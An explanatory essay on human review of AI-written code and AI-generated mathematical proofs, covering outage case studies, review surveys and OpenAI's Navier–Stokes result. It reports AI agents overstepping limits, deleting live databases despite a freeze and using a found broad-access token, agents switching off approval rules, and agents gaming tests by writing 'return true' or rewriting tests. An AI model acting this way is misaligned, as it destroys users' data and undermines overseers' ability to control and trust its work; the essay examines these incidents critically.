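The cause was merged code, but the code that did the damage was years old and should no longer have been on the server. Someone could have read every line of the new code without finding the problem. The missing human check was at deployment, where a second technician could have compared the eight servers, but Knight had no written procedure requiring this. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight also had no automatic limit to cut off the orders.

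Knight had released the code in stages, but the problem could not have appeared during them because the orders that triggered it began only after the last stage. The trades were also hard to undo. Knight could turn the server off, but the server had already bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares, and its orders had distorted the prices at which some other investors traded.

CrowdStrike's failure of July 19, 2024 reached far more machines. New versions of Falcon go through the stages described above, but Falcon also downloads small files that list the signs of an attack to look for. In 2024 CrowdStrike sent these files to all customers at once. The company stresses that they are configuration data, not code.

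CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the files, which could set conditions on 21 values, and Falcon, which supplied only 20. Earlier files had allowed anything in the 21st position, so Falcon never had to read it. The new file required a specific match there, so Falcon tried to read a value that did not exist. Because part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. A checking program had passed the file because it was written on the assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 values.

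CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, about 8.5 million Windows devices had crashed, less than 1% of the total, according to a Microsoft estimate cited in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The crashes affected hospitals and airlines, among others. Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that were already crashing each time they restarted. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again.

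The cause here was a data update. CrowdStrike's staff had relied on the checking program and the success of earlier files, and had not first tried the new file on a small group of computers. Customers could delay a new version of Falcon but not a data file. CrowdStrike has since started trying data files on a small group first and letting customers delay them. The case also widens premise 1. The file was data, as the company says, but it had its effects by execution because Falcon acted on its contents. A team that reviews every code change but lets data files through automatically leaves part of its software's behavior unchecked.

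### When an AI agent gives the command

Failures involving AI are now common, though nobody has a good measure of how common. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports on a survey in which about four in five organizations said AI code had caused them outages. That figure doesn't measure how many outages each organization had, or how many it would have had with human-written code. Hall warns against blaming AI for every failure, and cites the large Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of October 2025, which came from a timing error in ordinary automation software.

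In three of the most widely reported AI incidents, the problem was that an AI agent changed a live system directly, or reportedly did, not that a team had merged faulty code. In July 2025 the investor and entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent made by Replit, a company whose tools let people build software by describing what they want. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes.

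A direct command caused the deletion, and no person had to confirm it before it took effect. The freeze, whatever its form, did not remove the agent's access to the live data. Hall reports that Replit acknowledged the deletion and restored the data. The company had not properly separated development data from the live application's data, and it has since separated them by default.

The facts of the second case are in dispute. In December 2025, part of AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, went down. The Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours. According to the AI Incident Database, the newspaper also reported that several anonymous Amazon employees blamed Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* adds that Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and re-create the environment" in which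 the service ran.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. It also told CRN that Kiro by default asks for authorization before it acts. The two accounts are compatible, because an agent can delete an environment only if somebody has given it permission. If the newspaper's account is right, the cause was a direct command, and the missing check was a second person's approval for access to the live system. Amazon's reply supports the point about the missing approval, because the company has made peer review mandatory for such access.

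The best-documented case is from April 2026. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses and kept its data with Railway. Tom's Hardware reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a test environment. When the agent ran into an obstacle, it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database and its backups, which were both on that volume.

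Abdelwahab explains how this was possible in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account, far more than the task required. Railway gave people 48 hours to reverse the deletion of a volume on its website, but offered no such period when a program sent the same instruction through its programming interface.

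Railway knew about the difference. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about data that another customer had lost in mid-April, an employee explained that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) recorded a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, but Railway then recovered all of the company's data. Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable.

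A direct command also caused the PocketOS incident, and the missing check was a confirmation before permanent deletion. In TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane likewise puts more weight on the lack of a confirmation, the location of the backups and the broad token than on the model's behavior. Abdelwahab accepts that the token and the deletion rule were at fault, but also argues that agents differ from the people Railway designed its system for. A person who runs a command generally knows why they are running it and whether the system is live, whereas an agent relies on its interpretation of the task and may be wrong about both.

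This partly answers Amazon's point that the same thing could happen with any tool. An overly broad token can sit on a laptop for years without causing trouble because its users have no reason to touch the token. An agent that tries one route after another to finish a task is more likely to find it.

So far, though, the failures of human-written code have been much larger. Knight's error cost $460 million and CrowdStrike's stopped millions of computers, while the three agents disrupted one database, one regional service and one small company. The human-written code did more damage because it had more access. Knight's server could trade on the stock market without a limit, and CrowdStrike could change the behavior of millions of machines at once. An agent with the same access could do comparable damage.

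AI output can also disrupt a live system when a person acts on it. According to Hall, Amazon said that in other incidents, in its retail business, an engineer had followed advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer was a human check between the tool and the live system, but relied on the tool's advice.

Railway has since applied its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface. This allows a human check after the command, because customers now have two days to notice a deletion that nobody approved. The delay suits deletions because few people need data deleted immediately. The shop could not delay every card charge by two days, and Knight could not have delayed every trade, without giving up the speed their customers wanted.

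## What counts as human review of AI-written code, and how much of it happens

When the online shop merges its new retry code, GitHub may record that a colleague approved the change. Any of four things could have happened before that:

- The colleague read the 20 lines and worked out what they do when the bank takes the money but its reply gets lost.
- The colleague clicked the approval button without opening the file, perhaps because the tests had passed.
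- A second AI system examined the change, and the colleague went along with its verdict.
- The colleague ignored the code and tried out the program, by buying something in a test version of the shop and checking the bill.

Developers call all of these review, but they catch different mistakes. A reader who knows payment systems could notice that the retry has no idempotency key, but a colleague who never opens the file could not. An AI reviewer might spot the missing key, but its comment helps only if somebody acts on it or the shop's rules block the merge. Someone who tries out the program will see a double charge only if the trial includes a lost reply.

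Human review of code means that a person reads the code, understands the change well enough to judge it, and has the power to stop it. Approving or blocking code without reading it is only a human check. Such a check can still be useful, as when a manager blocks all releases the day before a big sale, but the manager isn't judging the code. A person who tries out the program is reviewing only how it behaves in the cases they tried. An AI system's examination isn't human review, although a person who follows up on its comments may end up reviewing the code.

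An approval recorded under a person's name may have been submitted by an AI agent. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes Bashi AI, a London startup whose software analyzes confidential financial documents for credit funds. From October 3 to October 16, 2026, GitHub required someone other than the author to approve every change to the startup's main code. All 263 merges, excluding automatic updates to outside libraries, met this rule. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an AI agent had submitted through the account of Manji, the technical lead. Sometimes the agent was passing on Manji's decision, and sometimes Manji had left the decision to the agent, but neither Manji nor GitHub recorded which.

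### Understanding, time and the power to refuse

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that approving AI-written work without comprehending it is meaningless. This is true of review, though not of all human checks, as the example of the manager before the sale shows. A reviewer has to know both what a change does and what it is for, and the purpose is often unclear from the code alone.

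*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) separates whether a change is correct from whether anyone can review it. Even a correct change is hard to review if it arrives with no explanation, no evidence of testing and nobody to answer questions. Reviewing an unfinished change can be easy if its author explains the aim and says where it might be wrong. The 239 practitioners surveyed were more likely to postpone or reject an AI-written change when they would have to explain and check it themselves, but they did not reject changes just because AI wrote them.

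Many reviewers say they don't fully understand the AI-written code they review. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say …*, reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In total, 82% said that developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging it. But 58% said they understood the intent of a change and not every detail, and another 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit benefits from the impression that human reviewers need help, though the 82% figure does little to support it. When Sonar, another vendor, asked a similar question, only 48% of more than 1,100 developers said they always verified AI-written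 code before committing it.

Reviewers also need time. Suppose one engineer at the shop receives 20 changes a day and spends 20 minutes reviewing each. That takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, most of a working day. If agents double the number of changes to 40, reviewing them with the same care takes more than 13 hours. The shop can add a second reviewer, cut the review time to 10 minutes per change, or let half the changes through unread.

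In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code. Many reviewers now use AI to read faster. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but found no evidence that this solves the problem of having too much code to review.

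Finally, a reviewer must be able to block a change. At Bashi AI, in the days before the strict period began, agents used their accounts' administrator rights to switch off the approval rule for individual merges. One merge script also recorded failed tests as passing. Manji concludes that teams should not give agents credentials with access to the controls meant to limit them.

### What the public records show

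*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in fairly popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review. Of the 12,975 with a review, 59% had only AI reviewers. People visibly took part in reviewing 5,350, or 16% of the total. These figures mostly describe one product, because OpenAI's Codex opened about 65% of the pull requests, according to the breakdown in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026).

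It would be easy to conclude that people neglect AI-written code in particular. But Duma and colleagues also compared 9,616 of these changes with 5,574 human-written ones from the same projects:

| Share of all pull requests in shared projects | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41% | 35% |
| Reviewed by AI and people | 24% | 14% |
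| Reviewed only by people | 6% | 17% |

In these projects, AI-written changes went unreviewed slightly less often than human-written ones, and people took part in reviewing about 30% of each. The big difference was in human-only review (last row), which was nearly three times as common for human-written changes. About a quarter of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on human-written changes.

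Subtracting the shared projects from the larger sample leaves projects in which 74% of AI-written changes had no recorded review. The 61% figure therefore depends heavily on which projects are in the sample. Some of the remaining projects may have only one active developer, who runs the agent and has no colleague to ask for a review.

Duma and colleagues point out that a maintainer, someone who looks after a project, may read and approve a change without leaving a comment. They counted such changes as unreviewed because they couldn't tell them apart from changes nobody had read. Their paper also doesn't report whether the pull requests were merged, and an unreviewed pull request usually does no harm if nobody merges it.

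*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written changes in its sample had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written changes, so developers seem to have begun treating the two alike.

But this result depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40% of agent-written changes, only the developer who had set the agent to work examined the change. The corresponding figure for human-written changes was 22%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. The developer may well understand the change, have time to read it and be free to reject it, but a second person would be more likely to notice a mistake in the original request.

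Another count suggests that people comment on most agent-written changes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 11,048 changes that more popular projects had merged or rejected, and only 1,249 of them had no human comment. Even if all 1,249 were among the 6,774 merged changes, at least 82% of the merged ones had a comment from a person. This figure and the 16% from Duma and colleagues come from the same collection of data, so the gap must come from which projects each team chose and what it counted, since a comment may be a question or a thank-you rather than a review.

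Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects up to June 2026. People formally reviewed about 80% of merged changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. For changes with signs of AI use, the share was typically about eight percentage points lower, and it was below 30% for accounts that submit changes in bulk. Reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as reviewers had written in early 2024. Part of that drop may come from wordier code, since the same number of comments on twice as many lines halves the rate. But the rate on changes without detected AI use also fell, to 46% of its early 2024 level.

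Most merged changes in active projects now get some kind of human review, but a typical review probably involves less scrutiny per line than it did two years ago. Scrutiny is also uneven. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that among developers working with AI, those who owned little of a project's code got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. One would expect the opposite, because core members know the code better.

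### How reviewers respond to more code

Public projects don't show what happens inside companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, July 2026, revised November 2026) uses the records of one mid-sized software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

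The company reached that level in ten months. Its total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the level of early 2025, because it also had more people writing code. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer about doubled. At these ratios, the shop's reviewer would have less than 10 minutes per change instead of 20 (20 × 1.5 ÷ 3.1 = 9.7). The changes also got longer, from a median of 35 lines to 61. A reviewer who still tried to read everything in the same working hours would go from about 34 seconds per line to under 10.

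At least one person reviewed 68% of the company's code changes, down from 89%, while an AI tool reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. People commented on 21% of changes, down from 39%, and still approved about half of all changes without a comment.

Because the total number of changes had tripled, people were still commenting on about two thirds more changes than before. But the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so roughly nine times as many changes went without human review. Human review is the same kind of bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues measured between written code and released software, except that here the company let code bypass it.

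Reverts, which are changes that cancel an earlier one, fell slightly as a proportion of all the company's pull requests. The number of reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, but the number of changes rose faster. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't claim that quality held up, because a revert happens only after somebody notices a problem. For example, a shop could bill customers twice for months before anyone traced the complaints to its retry code.

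This result could mean that the AI reviewers caught the mistakes people used to catch, that people never caught many of the mistakes that lead to reverts, or that the damage takes longer to appear than the study's window. The company was also an unusually favorable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories. The vendor Faros reports much worse results, with incidents per pull request up by 243% and merges without any review up by 31%. Osmani, who discusses these figures in *Agentic Code Review*, warns that Faros sells into this market. The study by He and colleagues is better evidence because they had no product to sell and followed the same developers over time, but it covers only one company.

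Reviewers may also relax as they get used to AI-written code. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30% in the earlier half of their reviews to 37% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between their earliest reviews and their latest. Meanwhile, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

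Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than well-founded trust does, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. But inline comments are a poor measure of inspection, since a reviewer who reads every line of a good change may have nothing to object to. Better code would therefore also produce more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out this explanation.

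### When the reviewer is another AI system

In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,109 agent-written pull requests with review comments, concentrating on the 2,456 that had no formal approval or rejection. Among these, projects merged 68% of those that only people had reviewed and 45% of those that only AI had reviewed.

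This doesn't show that AI review makes a change less likely to be merged. Only 281 changes were reviewed only by AI, and maintainers may review the changes they already want themselves and leave the rest to AI. A lower merge rate also doesn't mean worse software, since reviewers are supposed to reject bad changes. Chowdhury and colleagues also considered many of the AI comments noise. Of the 98 AI-only changes that projects closed without merging, 59 had comments that were mostly about something other than errors, security, design or performance.

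In that sample the AI reviewers only commented and never approved or rejected anything. But Manji notes that GitHub's Copilot reviewer can now submit approvals that count toward the number a project requires.

### The case for not reading the code

StrongDM, which makes access-control software, has gone further than most companies by forbidding people on its AI team to write or review code, according to *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026). McCarthy, a co-founder, thinks this became possible in late 2024, when agents on long tasks began to build on correct work instead of accumulating errors.

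The team still had to find out whether its software worked, and ordinary tests were not enough because agents cheated on them. An agent could pass a narrow test by writing `return true`, which makes the code give the result "true" whatever the input. An agent could also rewrite tests stored with the code so that the code passed.

StrongDM now uses scenarios, which are start-to-finish descriptions of what a user wants to do. It often keeps them outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them. An AI system judges each run of a scenario, and the team calculates what fraction of runs would probably satisfy the user. The agents also built working imitations of services the software depends on, such as Slack and Google Drive. With these, the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to cause on the real services.

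For the online shop, the equivalent would be an imitation bank that sometimes takes the money and then loses its reply. Testing against it could expose the double billing without anyone reading the retry code, probably more reliably than a tired reviewer on the fortieth change of the day. But people still have to think of including lost replies and notice the result. If replies get lost in one run out of 1,000, a program that double-bills every time this happens still passes 99.9% of runs.

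*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a similar approach at OpenAI, where a team that began with three engineers built a product for internal use in five months without writing any code by hand. The team produced about a million lines of code and merged 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. To read all the code between them, the engineers would each have had to read at least 2,300 lines every working day.

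People on the team may review a pull request but don't have to. The agent reviews its own change, asks other agents for reviews and keeps revising until those agents approve it. The agent can start a private copy of the application, operate it through a web browser and record a video of a bug before and after the fix. Automatic rules limit which parts of the code may depend on which others. The engineers decide what to build, turn users' feedback into requirements and check the results. They spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code until they gave that job to agents.

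Lopopolo justifies having few checks before a merge by saying that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." That is plausible for a trial version used mostly by colleagues, but much less so for a payment system, where customers have already lost money by the time a correction is made. Lopopolo also says that the approach would be irresponsible in a setting with less output, and that nobody knows yet how well such a codebase will stay coherent over years.

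Willison, a programmer, visited the StrongDM team in October 2025 and wrote about it in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software without even looking at the code* (2026). Willison was most impressed by the imitations of other services, and also finds the hidden scenarios fascinating. The scenarios resemble an outside testing team, which is expensive but effective at finding faults. Willison is less comfortable with the choice of product, and calls security software the last thing one would expect people to build from unreviewed AI code. Cost is another obstacle, as McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI use, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month.

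### Who answers for code nobody read

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects to StrongDM's method mainly on grounds of responsibility, though it grants that agent-written code may turn out better than human-written code. The law has generally been based on the assumption that somebody looked at the work, so it is unclear whether the engineers, the AI provider or the seller would be liable for a fault that no person ever saw. Customers who ask how a vendor built its software would be told about scenarios and satisfaction scores, which they have no standard for judging. And engineers who stop reading code for years may lose the ability to work out why something failed.

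The essay also objects that AI systems write the code and then judge whether it works. A person who tests someone else's program brings different assumptions, which expose mistakes. Two copies of the same AI model are more likely to miss the same mistakes.

Defenders of the method can answer part of this. People at StrongDM do look at some of the work, because they choose and shape the scenarios, as the essay says at the start. A team could also reduce shared blind spots by using a different company's model as the judge, although models trained on similar material may make similar mistakes. If someone has stated exactly what a piece of code must do, a formal proof could replace some of the reading.

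Liability doesn't have to depend on whether a person read the code. A court could hold the seller responsible for a faulty product no matter how the seller made it. Engineers already seem to separate accountability from reading. In the LeadDev survey, respondents were asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automatic system merges it. The most common answer, given by 48%, was the person who requested the change.

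None of this helps an engineer who has to repair a system that nobody understands. Bodkin and colleagues propose a remedy for AI companies, where they think the danger is greatest. Independent auditors would pick pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI assistance. If they could not, the company would have to pause releases that depended on that work. A random sample would be enough. If the staff failed to understand a quarter of the company's work, 17 random audits would find at least one such case with 99% probability (1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99). If they failed to understand only 5% of it, the same probability would require 90 audits. No company has yet tried the scheme.

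Others would save human reading for the changes that could do the most damage. CodeRabbit ships most of its own low-risk changes without human review, according to its chief executive, Harjot Gill. Gill would send any change to payment logic, access rules or database structure to an engineer who owns that area. Under this policy, an engineer would carefully read the shop's retry code but not a change to the color of a button. But a person or program must first sort the changes correctly. In the survey that CodeRabbit sponsored, 68% of respondents said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed a closer look.

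## How a mathematical proof comes to have consequences

A theorem has effects only when people take it up, so mathematicians can leave a new one in an archive for years before deciding how closely to check it, whereas a software team has to decide before a change starts running. People can take up a proof in four main ways: learning a method from it, building further theorems on its result, changing their beliefs, or turning the result into a procedure.

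Euclid's theorem that there is always a prime larger than n allows all four. The proof multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to n, a product written n!, and adds 1. A reader who sees why this works can adapt it to prove something new, such as that there is always a larger prime that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The adapted proof starts with N = 4 × n! − 1, which leaves a remainder of 3. Since N is odd, each of its prime factors leaves a remainder of 1 or 3. They can't all leave 1, because then N would too, so at least one leaves 3. That factor is larger than n, because otherwise it would divide both N and 4 × n!, and therefore their difference, 1. If n is 5, N is 479, which is itself prime. A reader couldn't get this argument from the statement of Euclid's theorem, so learning a method requires understanding the proof.

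Building on the result requires much less. Someone whose own proof needs a prime larger than a million can cite the theorem without knowing how Euclid proved it, as long as they know exactly what it states. Changing one's beliefs requires even less. A person who hoped to list every prime can give up after hearing from someone they trust that there is no last one.

Someone may need to understand a proof to extract a procedure from it, but others can then use the procedure without that understanding. For example, once somebody has extracted the search for a larger prime from Euclid's proof, a programmer can copy it without following the argument that it always works.

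### What OpenAI proved about fluids

By late September 2026, two weeks after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes theorem, most mathematicians trusted the result, but few had learned anything from the proof. The equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (how strongly the fluid resists flowing), and f is an outside force, such as stirring. The first two terms together give the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the condition on the right means the fluid can't be compressed. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalized sense, but nobody knew whether they always stay smooth or the speed can become infinite. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer.

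The official problem has four versions. Proving version A or B would show that the motion stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down. OpenAI proved C and D. Duraiswami (2026), in *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls*, restates the theorem that for every viscosity above zero, there is a smooth force, confined to a limited region and period, that takes a fluid from rest to unlimited speed at time 1 while its total energy stays bounded. Many researchers had paid little attention to the force, but Scientific American credits the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with seeing that it might be enough to make the equations break down.

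In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company describes the solution as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. It may seem impossible for the speed to become infinite without infinite energy, but a short calculation shows how it can happen. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, describe the vortex with a quantity λ that shrinks to zero as the breakdown approaches. The core's radius shrinks in proportion to λ and its length in proportion to λ^(1−δ), while its speed grows in proportion to λ^(−1−δ), where δ is a positive number below 1/200. Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the energy in the core is proportional to

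λ² × λ^(1−δ) × λ^(−2−2δ) = λ^(1−3δ)

The exponent is positive, so this energy goes to zero. When the radius has shrunk by a factor of 1,000, the speed has grown slightly more than 1,000-fold, but the core contains about a thousandth of its original energy.

A flow with these proportions doesn't quite satisfy the equations. The construction adds rapidly oscillating pulses that cancel most of the error, and the rest is smooth enough to serve as the outside force.

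OpenAI began work on September 1, after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems. It set groups of AI agents to work on all the open prize problems and on some others it thought were easier. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours, showing that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down with no outside force. OpenAI then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and moved more agents to the problem. The group that solved it had about 10,000 agents and finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. The Lean proof took another 17 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) uses OpenAI's public prices to estimate that the computing for the Navier–Stokes solution cost roughly $6 million to $10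 million.

The Navier–Stokes agents had therefore used the Euler proof, which other agents had written, before any outside mathematician saw it. This shows that AI systems can pass methods to one another without a person reading them. A changed belief can also have large effects, even if no proof exists. OpenAI had started the effort because of a false rumor about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who had solved a version of the Euler problem but neither of the prize problems.

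Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI, or its agents, knew more about the pair's approach than the company admits. If he is right, the agents also used a method that its discoverers had not yet published. OpenAI denies using the pair's prompts or proofs, though it says it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

### What mathematicians and engineers took from it

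The mathematicians NPR interviewed believed the proof was correct, mainly because of the Lean version, although there is a dispute over whether the written and formal proofs match. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the 166 pages don't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones or explain where else the ideas might apply. He thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting, but said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much."

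Specialists were already using the details of OpenAI's construction to prove further results. In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) identified two of its features: the core is exactly symmetric around its axis, and the flow, averaged around that axis, obeys particular limits on how fast it can grow. They proved that a flow with both features cannot break down if the force is real-analytic, a stricter condition than being smooth. A force of zero meets that condition, so simply removing the force from a construction like OpenAI's would not produce a breakdown. The unforced version of the problem was still open that month, but anyone trying to construct a breakdown without a force would have to give up at least one of the two features.

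Constantin and colleagues took up the method without having to trust OpenAI, because their theorem covers any flow with the two features and would hold even if OpenAI's proof had a mistake. Other researchers have used the result as a test case. *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) proposes conditions that guarantee smooth motion and compares them with the forced breakdown. If OpenAI's flow met such a condition all the way to the breakdown, the condition would be wrong.

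Lei and Ren, of Fudan University, took on the rewriting that Gómez-Serrano had called for. Their first paper came out the same month and covers only part of the proof, yet it runs to at least 179 pages, more than OpenAI's entire manuscript. It includes a simplified model that explains the vortex's inner core more clearly. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) deals with the pulses, and its acknowledgments mention AI tools that helped prepare and polish the text. In Part I, Lei and Ren write that they "claim no original mathematical contribution". This is modest, since others could not easily learn the method until these two experts had written a book-length explanation.

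The theorem gave engineers no reason to change their work. In *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, Kovac asked Justin Beroz, who runs a company specializing in turbulence, how the proof affects engineering. The short answer was "not much." Engineers already treat the fluid equations as an approximation that works within certain limits. They also had no reason to expect the flow in OpenAI's proof to occur in a real pipe or around a real wing, because it requires a very contrived force.

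The climate scientist Schneider (2026) explains in *Headlines and inside stories* that no real fluid reaches infinite speed. Once the energy is concentrated at a small enough scale, compression and the motion of individual molecules start to matter, and the equations no longer describe the fluid. In ordinary turbulence, viscosity turns the energy into heat at a larger scale, where the equations still hold. The theorem therefore concerns a situation that doesn't arise in engineers' calculations.

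The proof also doesn't provide a better way to do those calculations. According to Beroz, a new airplane can take a decade and $30 billion to develop, and about half of that goes on building and testing physical prototypes because the simulation software is poor. A new method for simulating turbulence could change that, and Beroz thinks the proof might eventually lead to one. Buckmaster told NPR that a deeper understanding of the equations could improve models of turbulence and lift. But someone would first have to find such a method, in the proof or elsewhere, turn it into software and test it against real airflow.

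Schneider adds that people can trust a weather forecast that nobody can explain because they can check it the next day. But they can't test an aircraft before building it or check a climate projection for decades, so to trust these they need a chain of reasoning whose links they can test separately. A Lean proof can establish the link from the equations to a mathematical conclusion. People need measurements to establish the separate link between the equations and the air in a particular design.

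### Whether understanding is the real product

Some mathematicians think that a proof nobody understands misses the main purpose of mathematics. William Thurston, a Fields Medalist, made the classic case for this view in 1994. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) quotes his sentence "What we are producing is human understanding" and his comparison of measuring progress in theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes.

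Collas calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work and says its product is understanding. AI is making theorems and proofs very easy to produce. Machines can now do most of the work of ensuring that a proof is correct, but people still have to read it, connect it with other work, repair it and teach it. This takes years, and Collas points out that nobody pays for it directly.

On this view, a solution can even do damage by discouraging people from looking for a better one. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes a small case that did not involve AI. After leaving academia to found a company, Bessis announced a theorem as a remark on the last slide of a conference talk, but never wrote out the proof. Bessis hoped a young mathematician would develop the idea, but came to think that claiming the result had removed the incentive for anyone else to write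 it up.

Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, had the same fear on a larger scale. On September 3, five days before OpenAI's announcement, he warned in a post that a mainly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes might arrive in a way that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances." The post appears in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026).

People can make advances by working on a problem even if they fail to solve it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. Gowers took the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, wrote down the gaps between them (7, 19, 37, 61), then the gaps between those (12, 18, 24), and then the gaps between those (6, 6). Gowers then tried other powers and found that nth powers always end in a constant, n!. The proof attempt failed, but Gowers learned a good deal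 from it. The blog Computational Complexity mentions a similar case among professionals, in which a failed attempt to prove something else led to published results on trading computing time against memory.

Gowers nevertheless declined to sign *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, and Schneider reports that Gowers thinks badly written AI proofs are probably a temporary annoyance. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes over time. Nguyen's example is the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its proof took decades and covers thousands of pages, and no individual can fully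 absorb it. Interpreting what an AI system produces may likewise take a "village" of mathematicians.

The classification is a good example because mathematicians use it all the time in other proofs without having read most of its own proof, and their results are no less useful for that. They can use a computer-checked theorem in the same way, with more reason to trust it. The theorem can be used immediately, even if nobody looks into why it is true until later.

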